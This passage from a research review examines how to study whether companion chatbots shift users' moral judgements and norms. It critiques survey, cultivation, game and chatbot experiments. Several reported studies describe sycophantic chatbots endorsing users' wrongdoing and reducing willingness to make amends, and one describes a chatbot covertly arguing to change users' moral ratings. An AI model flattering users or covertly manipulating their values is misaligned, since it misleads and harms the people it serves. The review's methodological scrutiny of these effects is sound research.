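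Researchers could keep Folk and Dunn's four surveys but replace the loneliness questions with judgements of specific acts and perceived norms. They would need to reconsider the four-month gap between surveys, which could miss an effect that fades within weeks. They would also need many more companion users. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and if 28 per cent of them used chatbots socially, that is about 270 people, some of whom may only have asked for advice. Dropout could also bias the result if the men whose views had hardened most stopped answering soonest.

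*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* gives a sense of what coefficients to expect. It applied the random-intercept model to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over, surveyed four times in about ten years. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (β = −0.07, in standard deviations), but loneliness did not predict later use. A survey of a few hundred users could easily miss an effect of that size on norms, in either direction.

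### Television and the missing controls

The communication researcher George Gerbner spent decades studying a similar question about television. His cultivation theory holds that the more television people watch, the more their view of the world comes to resemble what television shows. *Violence Profile No. 11* compared a record of 1,674 programmes, going back to 1967, with surveys of viewers. Heavy viewers were more likely to give what Gerbner's team called the television answer, for example by overestimating the danger of violence. In this report's terms, such an answer is closer to a perceived norm than to a moral judgement.

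Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found in Toronto in 1979 that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. People in dangerous areas presumably stayed in more, watched more television and had good reason to be afraid. The sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch then reanalysed the surveys Gerbner's team had used. The effects disappeared when they added demographic controls, and they argued that the original pattern reflected which groups watch a lot of television.

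Gerbner's team replied that television draws different groups towards a shared outlook, which they called mainstreaming. Heavy viewing might make one group more fearful and another less so, and the average across groups could then hide both effects. The same could happen with chatbots. But almost any pattern can be made to fit mainstreaming after the fact, so researchers have to say in advance which groups they expect to shift and in which direction.

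Later work has estimated the average very precisely but has not settled the argument. Morgan and Shanahan put it at 0.09 after two decades of research. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, pooled 406 samples and got 0.107. For television and attitudes to gender roles the figure is 0.10, falling to about 0.07 in samples that report adjusted results. Stable selection would keep these figures steady over five decades, though defenders take the steadiness as a sign of a real and lasting influence. Pooling hundreds of surveys with the same bias gives a precise estimate of the effect and the bias combined.

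### Violent games over months and years

Researchers who study violent games have relied more on panel surveys, which at least let them adjust for players' initial aggression. The table shows how the pooled estimates fall as the controls and measures improve.

| Analysis | Link between violent play and later aggression |
|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusting for earlier aggression | 0.106 |
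| Prescott and colleagues, with all available controls | 0.078 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 |
| Drummond and colleagues, standardised measures of aggression only | 0.026 |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with at least three of six good practices | 0.012 |

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants. Hull told Scientific American that the team designed the analysis to test criticisms of the field that he thought were untrue. Violent game play was still linked to physical aggression after the controls were applied, though the changes in behaviour were not large.

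Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people. They objected that Prescott and colleagues had missed several studies and had sometimes recorded larger effects than the original papers reported. They also argue that methodological flaws alone can produce coefficients this small. (Whether a link below 0.10 would matter if it were real is a separate dispute.)

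The last row of the table is strong evidence for the sceptics, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of ten samples. Most of the studies of Latino youths also came from one Texas city and used well-validated questionnaires, so the effects of ethnicity and measurement quality are hard to separate. Prescott and colleagues had found no significant effect among Hispanic participants and treated this as a possible ethnic difference. Drummond and colleagues attribute it to the better questionnaires. Their explanation is simpler, because there is no good reason to think Latino teenagers are immune to any effect of video games.

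Drummond and colleagues also found slightly smaller effects in longer studies. This is weak evidence against the idea that harm builds up over time, because a longer gap between surveys is not the same as more hours of play.

*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (Greitemeyer, 2019) surveyed 2,502 Americans and reached 980 of them again six months later. In the first survey, people who played more violent games reported more aggression (r = 0.15). After adjustment, friends' play significantly predicted a person's later aggression (β = 0.09), but the person's own play did not (β = −0.07). Greitemeyer concludes that aggression spreads from players to the people around them.

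The correlations also allow a duller explanation. Friends' play in the first survey correlated at 0.18 with the participant's aggression in that survey, and again at 0.18 with it six months later. Aggression correlated at 0.50 with itself. In the formula that produced the false vicious circle above, those numbers give:

(0.18 − 0.50 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.18²) ≈ 0.09

Fixed differences between people would be enough to produce the published coefficient without contagion. The information about friends also came from the participants, who may have assumed that their friends were like them. With only two surveys, Greitemeyer could not have used the random-intercept model. Greitemeyer explains the null result on people's own play by saying that a single question measured play and that individual studies will often miss a small effect. Both points are reasonable, but they would explain away almost any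 null result.

#### Games and sexism

*Sexist Games = Sexist Gamers?* (Breuer, Kowert and colleagues, 2015) is the closest study to the question about chatbots and contempt for women. The researchers followed 824 German players for three years and found no relation between sexist attitudes and either daily play or favourite type of game. Their sexism scale was brief and asked about gender roles, so it could have missed hostility towards women. Dropout also reduced the sample from 4,500 players in the first survey to 902 in the third, according to TechRaptor's *Study Finds No Link Between Sexism and Gaming* (2015).

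A much larger survey of more than 13,000 adolescents did find a link between gaming and sexism. PsyPost's *Researchers find video games influence sexist attitudes* (2017) presents this as an effect of gaming, although selection could explain it. *Counter-Stereotypical Career-Related Media Content and Adolescents' Professional Sexism*, a panel study from Belgium, found that teenagers who often watched series and posts about women bosses showed less sexism about careers, according to PsyPost's *Teens who frequently watch girlboss content exhibit lower professional sexism* (2023). Selection could explain this link too, since teenagers who already favour equality may well choose such content.

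The broadest estimate comes from Christa Nater and colleagues, who pooled 257 studies with 132,933 participants in *Misogynous messages in the media increase hostility to women* (2026). People exposed to such media were more hostile to women by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.26, where g is nearly the same as Cohen's d). The analysis covers openly degrading content, so it is more relevant to chatbots than research on total viewing. But it combines experiments with surveys, so selection may have inflated the average. The University of Bern's *Consumption of misogynistic media content increases negative reactions towards women* still gives the paper's earlier title, which says that exposure "relates to" hostility. That wording describes the survey results more accurately than "increase" does.

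### What users report and what the logs show

All these designs require data on what people were exposed to, and most researchers get it by asking them. People forget, and they may not count a chat during a commute as companionship. If reported use correlates at 0.5 with real use and the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.2 between use and hostility will appear as 0.1.

But the errors may not be random. People who are ashamed of a violent role-play may leave it out, while those who see nothing wrong with it report it freely. The survey would then show a link between violent role-play and tolerance of violence even if the role-play had changed nobody. Research on games suggests such errors can matter. In the studies that Drummond and colleagues pooled, the link between violent games and aggression averaged 0.079 where researchers relied on players' own accounts of how violent their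 games were, and 0.028 where they used independent ratings.

Total hours are also a poor measure, and not only for chatbots. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 66 samples and found stronger links for particular kinds of content than for social media use in general.

Chat logs solve much of this problem because they record when a conversation took place, how long it lasted and what each side wrote. Researchers could count how often a chatbot affirmed contempt for women and, more usefully, check who introduced the subject. Contempt that the chatbot brought up unprompted is closer to an outside influence than contempt the user asked for, which partly reflects the user's own attitudes. Even the unprompted remarks, though, may have been shaped by earlier chats with the same user.

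Researchers can also use chat logs to correct users' descriptions of themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed chatbot users and collected chats from some of them. The chats showed that some people used the chatbot as a companion even though they hadn't given companionship as their reason for using it. A study that sorted people by their stated motive would have put some of these users in the comparison group and so understated any difference between the groups.

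Researchers can get logs from companies or ask users to donate them. A company can supply complete records for many users, but it controls access and can't see what they do on rival apps. Donors can share logs from several apps and answer questions about their attitudes. But people with the most embarrassing histories are the least likely to share them, and donors can delete conversations first. Researchers should at least compare the survey answers of people who donate with those of people who refuse.

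Public posts are a third kind of record. A team led by Aalto University in Finland studied nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit, comparing their language in the year before they first mentioned the chatbot with their language in the year after, and comparing them with similar users. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The same method could track how men write about women, without asking them anything. But in the team's interviews with 18 users of AI companions, people often said they had turned to the chatbots after a bereavement or a breakup. A man whose girlfriend has just left him may write more bitterly about women that year with or without a chatbot, and a comparison user with a similar posting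 history may not have been through a breakup.

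## What experiments with a single conversation show

Researchers can keep breakups, and every other difference between users and non-users, from skewing the comparison by randomly assigning each person a chatbot. Most such experiments last a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel makes the user less willing to make amends.

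Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, using 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

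On 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the endorsement rate was 47 per cent among replies that took a clear side. The median model took a side on only about 1,430 of the statements, so outright endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged at fault in a quarrel, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to defend or criticise them. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, try to make things better, or change something about themselves.

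After the live chat, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The gaps were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical ones. Neither a warm, chatty style nor believing that the reply came from a human made a detectable difference to these judgements.

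These gaps are differences between the effects of praise and criticism, because the control chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. In the live chat, users' average rating of how far they were in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. If people would have rated themselves 5.2 without any chatbot, the whole gap came from the critical chatbot lowering their ratings, whereas if they would have said 4.2, it came from the sycophantic one raising them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

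So the result fits only one of the two definitions of harm that Knox and colleagues use. It is good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people less willing to make amends than a more critical one would, but not that it leaves them less willing than if they had used no chatbot. No one knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts either, so some of these people may not have owed anyone an apology.

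The ratings also concern one person's conduct in one quarrel. Someone could become surer that she was right to leave a friend off a guest list and still think excluding friends is wrong. Normalisation requires the general judgement to change, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

### When the comparison is neutral

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) adds the missing comparison with neutral replies. Language models tend to agree with users even when they aren't told to, so the team produced each neutral reply in two steps. GPT-4o first answered with no instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any affirming language.

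In a three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one. To test whether the chatbot had turned them against the people they had quarrelled with, the team ran an extra preregistered study with 1,099 participants. After one conversation about a conflict, those with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those with the neutral chatbot did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

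This does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared affirmation with disapproval and asked people about themselves. The later study compared affirmation with neutrality and asked about the other person. A user can come away believing they did nothing wrong without also blaming the other person.

The null result weakens one explanation of the earlier finding. Cheng and colleagues noticed that sycophantic replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, and suggested that this narrows users' attention to themselves. If so, users of a sycophantic chatbot should have become worse at taking the other person's perspective than users of a neutral one, but the later study found no such difference. It could still have missed a small effect. If its 1,099 participants were split evenly, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.17, and a lower chance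 of detecting anything smaller.

The sycophantic chatbot did have some effects compared with the neutral one. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). These are changes in what people expect of one another, so they are more relevant to norm leakage than to contempt for anyone.

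An experiment with four groups could settle what Cheng and colleagues left open. Three groups would each use a different chatbot (sycophantic, neutral or critical), and the fourth would use none. Researchers would ask everyone about their own conduct, the other person's conduct and the general rule.

Telling users that a chatbot flatters them seems to do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, gave 2,610 people the sycophantic chatbot and showed some of them a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less, but their sense of being in the right and their willingness to make amends hardly differed from those of the others (d below 0.1 in every case). However, the team had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only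 if the data ruled out anything as large as d = 0.15. Only one of the four comparisons (two versions of the warning, two outcomes) met that standard, so a small protective effect remains possible.

### Ratings pushed towards the middle

Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong studied a chatbot that argues with the user. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler or a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating without disclosing that aim. For the other four, which served as controls, it made small talk about things like cats and dogs.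 About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. High ratings fell and low ratings rose, and both changes were still there after two weeks. The control ratings averaged about 5.4 throughout. Teng and colleagues conclude that a few minutes with a chatbot can lastingly change moral values.

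But the chatbot pushed most ratings in the direction in which they would probably have moved anyway. A person who gives an act 8 out of 9 may hold a severe view of it, or may simply be in a severe mood. The mood will probably have passed by the next time, so very high ratings tend to come down and very low ones to go up. This is regression to the mean, and a standard formula predicts its size:

expected retest = mean + reliability × (first rating − mean)

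Reliability here is the correlation between two ratings of the same act when nobody has tried to persuade the person in between. The participants' first ratings averaged 6.06. If the reliability is 0.8, an average first rating of 7.49 should fall, and one of 3.19 should rise, without any persuasion:

6.06 + 0.8 × (7.49 − 6.06) ≈ 7.20

6.06 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 6.06) ≈ 3.76

The 0.8 is an assumption. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found 0.66 for moral dilemmas rated about a week apart, so the table shows both. The observed figures in the table come from the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions.

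| | Chatbot argued for leniency | Chatbot argued for strictness |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7.49 | 3.19 |
| Expected retest, reliability 0.8 | 7.20 | 3.76 |
| Expected retest, reliability 0.66 | 7.00 | 4.17 |
| Observed just after the conversation | 7.10 | 4.44 |
| Observed two weeks later | 6.97 | 4.67 |

With a reliability of 0.8, regression to the mean would produce about three-quarters of the immediate fall in the high ratings and a little under half of the rise in the low ones. With a reliability of 0.66, it would produce nearly all of the shift towards leniency at two weeks, but about half a point of the shift towards strictness would remain. Among all 47 people who returned, the high ratings fell slightly further, to 6.81, which would leave about a fifth of a point that could be due to the chatbot.

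#### Why the control scenarios don't help

The average rating for the control scenarios barely moved, but that doesn't rule out this problem. The researchers sorted the persuaded ratings into high and low ones, and in the main analysis compared them with the average of all the control ratings. High ratings that drift down and low ratings that drift up cancel out in that average, so it could stay at 5.4 even if every extreme rating moved towards the middle.

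The team's overall measure of persuasion has the same flaw. In the persuaded scenarios, a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one both count as successes, so regression to the mean adds to the score. In the control scenarios, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so the regression largely cancels out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this in a supplementary analysis that also split the control ratings at 5. Neither the high nor the low control ratings changed significantly over the few minutes of conversation, while the persuaded ones did. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect. Regression to the mean is probably small over such a short time, because people remember the rating they just gave.

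The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Between the conversation and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers treat this as a sign that the persuasion persisted. It could equally mean that both sets of ratings ended a similar distance below where they began. Comparing the total change from first rating to follow-up would distinguish the two explanations, but the supplementary analysis compares only the separate stages.

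A better experiment would choose the direction of the push at random, regardless of the first rating. Regression to the mean would then affect both directions equally, and any difference between them would be due to the chatbot. The experiment would also include a chatbot that discusses the act without pushing, because thinking about the act for five minutes might moderate an extreme rating without any persuasion.

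Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks. The researchers also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have noticed that a chatbot was arguing for a position and still liked it.

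### From the chatbot to the next person

Norm leakage requires an effect on how users treat other people. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments behind the d = 0.24 that Gu and colleagues cite. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption for a photo with a partner. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was always GPT-4. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it lower. In a second study, the gap was nearly as large when participants knew that Taylor would never see the rating (d = 0.21).

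Participants were more demanding towards the supposed AI, as norm leakage would predict, although they were not significantly less polite. The effect can't be due to better captions from the AI, since 946 other people found the captions from both groups equally funny. But because no group worked alone, the experiment can't show whether people were harsher than usual after working with an AI or kinder than usual after working with Alex. If a friendly exchange with a person makes people more generous for a few minutes, those who talk to a chatbot would only be missing that brief effect.

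In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. Across two studies, 4,171 people played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a human, and then ten more with a real person. The first partner was always a simple program that made choices but did not converse.

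People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next human they played. In the first study, their odds of cooperating were about half those of the others (an odds ratio of 0.48). But many of them also doubted that the second partner was human, which could explain some of the difference. In the second study, the researchers paired people without regard to whom they had played before, and the groups no longer differed in this doubt. The odds ratio was then 0.74, which would lower a 60 per cent chance of cooperating to about 53 per cent.

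The first partner's behaviour also affected how participants treated the next human, whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. They cooperated more after a partner that always cooperated or one that copied their last move, and less after one that always acted selfishly. In the second study, the benefit of a cooperative partner disappeared within about five rounds, while the harm from a selfish one appeared after a few rounds and lasted to the end of the game. These effects were measured over minutes, and choices in a game differ greatly from role-play or affirmation. Still, the result suggests that a well-designed artificial partner can improve how people treat one another, at least briefly.

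### Towards tolerance, for a week or for five

Some researchers have used chatbots to make people more tolerant, copying deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, sympathetic conversations with voters about a group the voters may dislike. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. They instructed GPT-4o to fit its arguments to each person's moral values, such as fairness or respect for authority. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to it were more supportive than those who had not, by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the measure and the analysis.

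A week later, none of the effects was reliably above zero in the most careful analysis. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as fading, but the measures behaved differently:

| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (SD) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Agreement with equal rights (SD) | 0.088 | 0.087 |

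By the second survey, the effect on willingness to act had nearly vanished. The effect on agreement with equal rights had not shrunk, but only 1,155 people responded, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Some of the first-day effect may also have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only one group had just heard a case for transgender rights.

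Dropout was also uneven. In the first survey, 12.2 per cent of the chatbot group left before the end, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If those who left were the people the chatbot annoyed most, those who stayed would look more tolerant even if nobody had changed. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with a scripted chatbot on the same subject. Its adjusted estimates were positive, but under worst-case assumptions about uneven dropout, the study could not rule out an effect of zero.

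Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a stronger control in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. All 1,108 participants talked to an AI, about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice slightly (d = −0.12), and a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale was still detectable five weeks later. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked participants about their own experience of immigration, they said they had none, and the AI then told them a particular immigrant's story. Purely factual exchanges did not predict any change.

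The effects of one conversation therefore do not always fade within days. These experiments differ too much in their topics, controls and measures to show why one effect lasted and others did not.

### From one conversation to hundreds

The experiments show that a short exchange with a chatbot can shift what people report about right and wrong, in either direction. Some of the ways this happens are through argument, personal stories and, at least compared with criticism, simple affirmation. These findings support the third link in the chain, a change in the user's judgement. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot that agrees with a user's contempt for women makes the user more contemptuous, or measured what participants thought other people do or approve of.

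It is tempting to multiply. If one conversation shifts people by 0.1 standard deviations, a hundred would shift them by ten, which is absurd. A slightly better model lets some of the accumulated shift fade before the next conversation. If every conversation adds the same amount and the same fraction always survives, the total approaches a limit:

long-run shift = shift per conversation / (1 − fraction that survives)

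If each conversation shifts a user's moral views by 0.1 and half of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation, the total shift levels off at 0.2. If 95 per cent survives, it levels off at 2.0. A shift of 0.2 would be hard to notice in daily life, while a shift of 2.0 would transform a person's outlook. An experiment without a follow-up cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

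Even a follow-up may not help much in predicting the effects of long-term use. In the study by Crabtree and colleagues, about a fifth of the effect on willingness to act remained after one week, compared with 99 per cent of the effect on agreement with equal rights. If people had such a conversation every week, and each had the same effect and faded at the same rate, willingness to act would eventually rise by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but agreement with equal rights would rise by nearly eight. Opinions don't move that far, so later conversations must have less effect than the first. People get close to full agreement, grow bored with an argument they have heard before, and have friends who disagree with them.

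Long-term use could also have a larger effect than this model predicts. A user may take weeks to trust a companion chatbot, and one that remembers earlier conversations can keep returning to the same grievance, which a chatbot used once in an experiment cannot do. A null result after one conversation is therefore weak evidence that months of use are harmless. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more inclined to return to the chatbot that had taken their side. Outside the laboratory, the people most affected by affirmation might therefore receive the most of it, whereas everyone in an experiment has just one conversation.

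## Trials that assign people to weeks of chatbot use

Trials that randomly assign people to weeks of chatbot conversations can show whether the effect of the first conversation grows, levels off or fades. Several teams have run such trials. None has reported whether weeks of use changed anyone's moral judgements or perceived norms, but the trials do show how people's responses to a chatbot change over time, and researchers could easily add questions about norms to most of them.

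### Setting the dose

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to treat it as a friend. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama, Meta's open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and half debated British politics.

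A language model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each of its layers. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and self-revealing, the other cool and formal. From these they trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely:

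steered numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five warmth settings (λ), from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (warmest). Steering the model this way is more complicated than giving it a written instruction to be friendly, but users can talk a chatbot out of an instruction. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style, models given written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly moved. The drawback for studying norms is that steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

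People responded most to moderate warmth. Their engagement with the chatbot, attachment to it and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A trial that compared only the coldest and warmest settings would have underestimated the effect of warmth. A trial about contempt for women could have the same problem if it tested only the extremes, since a chatbot that agrees occasionally might be more persuasive than one that agrees effusively.

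The appeal of the warm versions also faded. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People with warm chatbots felt sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased in every group, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

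Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, but people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones, which complicates the questionnaire findings.

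Half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed, but the memory didn't change how much they liked the chatbot and moved them only 3 points towards seeing it as a friend rather than a tool. This is some evidence that memory doesn't make a companion much more influential, at least within a month.

#### One conversation or twenty

The trial result closest to a change in norms was a change in beliefs about AI. After four weeks, people who used warm chatbots scored 5 points higher than people who used cold ones on questions about whether AI systems are conscious and have feelings. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session, the difference was less than a point. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

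That may be right, but the people who had a single session answered the questions about a month later, while the others answered on their last day of use. A single session might have changed beliefs just as much, with the effect fading before the questions were asked. People were also not randomly assigned to the two studies. A trial of norms should randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and question both groups immediately after their last conversation and again a month later.

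Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss a moral dilemma with the chatbot every week. In another task, participants discussed giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results are being kept for a separate paper. They could show whether people become easier to persuade over the weeks, but they are less likely to show whether months of agreeable chat weaken moral views that the user and chatbot never debate, which is closer to what critics fear.

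Before the trial, participants also said whether they thought relationships between humans and AI are permissible. If they had answered again at the end, the change in their answers would have directly measured normalisation. The paper uses the answers only to sort people into sceptics and enthusiasts.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues tested something closer to the campaigners' worry in a three-week trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations, on topics chosen from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics so that the user was considering, or had already done, something questionable, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice than the other two. If affirmation makes people morally complacent,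 this trial had a fair chance of detecting it.

People who had the sycophantic chatbot mostly ended up similar to those who had the neutral one. They were about as willing to admit they might be wrong (d = 0.01), rated themselves about as favourably against the average person (d = 0.06), felt about as well understood by other people (d = −0.08) and spent about as much time with others (d = −0.03). With roughly 340 people in each group, the margin of error on these figures is about 0.15 in either direction, so small effects remain possible.

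Two outcomes did differ. People with the sycophantic chatbot came closer to preferring its advice over that of friends and family (d = 0.19). On an exploratory measure, they were also less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20).

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they were in the right than one with a critical chatbot did. If that certainty accumulated, 12 conversations should have made people less humble, but the trial detected no effect on humility. Perhaps people can feel vindicated in one quarrel after another without becoming more self-righteous in general. Or perhaps most of the difference between the two chatbots came from the critical one making people less sure.

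It is also unclear whether people grow more receptive to a chatbot as they get to know it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt slightly better understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this feeling declined by nearly 2 points a week.

Ibrahim and colleagues do not report participants' moral judgements or perceived norms, though their design would have suited both. Someone who has spent three weeks discussing whether to end a friendship could easily rate how wrong it is to end one and estimate how many people would do it. Participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* similarly rated how wrong other acts were after five minutes of conversation.

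### Compared with what?

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships). The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. None of the trial's scales covered moral judgements or perceived norms.

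With 155 people finishing, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the null results are weak evidence that Replika is harmless. The trial also tested only whether Replika affects people differently from another solitary pastime involving words.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more (a rank correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes its influence to carry over to relationships with people. But some participants attributed minds to the word games, and they too reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33), so part of the correlation for Replika may come from people who give high ratings to everything.

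An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose researchers recruit young men after a breakup and have some of them talk about it every evening with a sycophantic chatbot. A month later, these men average 44 on a 100-point scale of hostility to women. The other groups might look like this:

| Comparison group | Average | Chatbot group's difference | What the difference measures |
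|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 40 | +4 | The whole experience, including a month of dwelling on the breakup |
| Neutral chatbot | 41 | +3 | The affirmation |
| Diary | 43 | +1 | The chatbot's replies, beyond the effect of putting a grievance into words |
| Human partner | 45 | −1 | Talking to a chatbot instead of a person |

All four differences would be correct, and a campaigner and a company could each quote the one they preferred. Deciding whether to allow such chatbots requires the first comparison, and deciding how they should behave requires the second. The comparison with a human partner matters if the men would otherwise complain to a friend, who might be even more willing to criticize the ex-girlfriend. Folk and Dunn, with other colleagues, have compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer, but they were studying loneliness.

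The study by Kirk and colleagues gives a real example. People who discussed their emotions with the chatbot for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who debated politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). This difference alone doesn't show that discussing emotions did harm, because the emotions group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the politics group was better off. However, the comparison with the single-session group wasn't randomised, so it is less reliable than the comparison between the emotions and politics groups.

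A group without any AI is also hard to arrange. A third of the participants recruited by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and people with no assigned chatbot can open their own. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) told their comparison group to use AI as usual. The other participants used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. This design tests the effect of extra use on people who may already use chatbots a lot. The weekly surveys measured how much participants liked being with other people, but not what they thought was right or what they thought others approved of.

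### A correlation inside a trial

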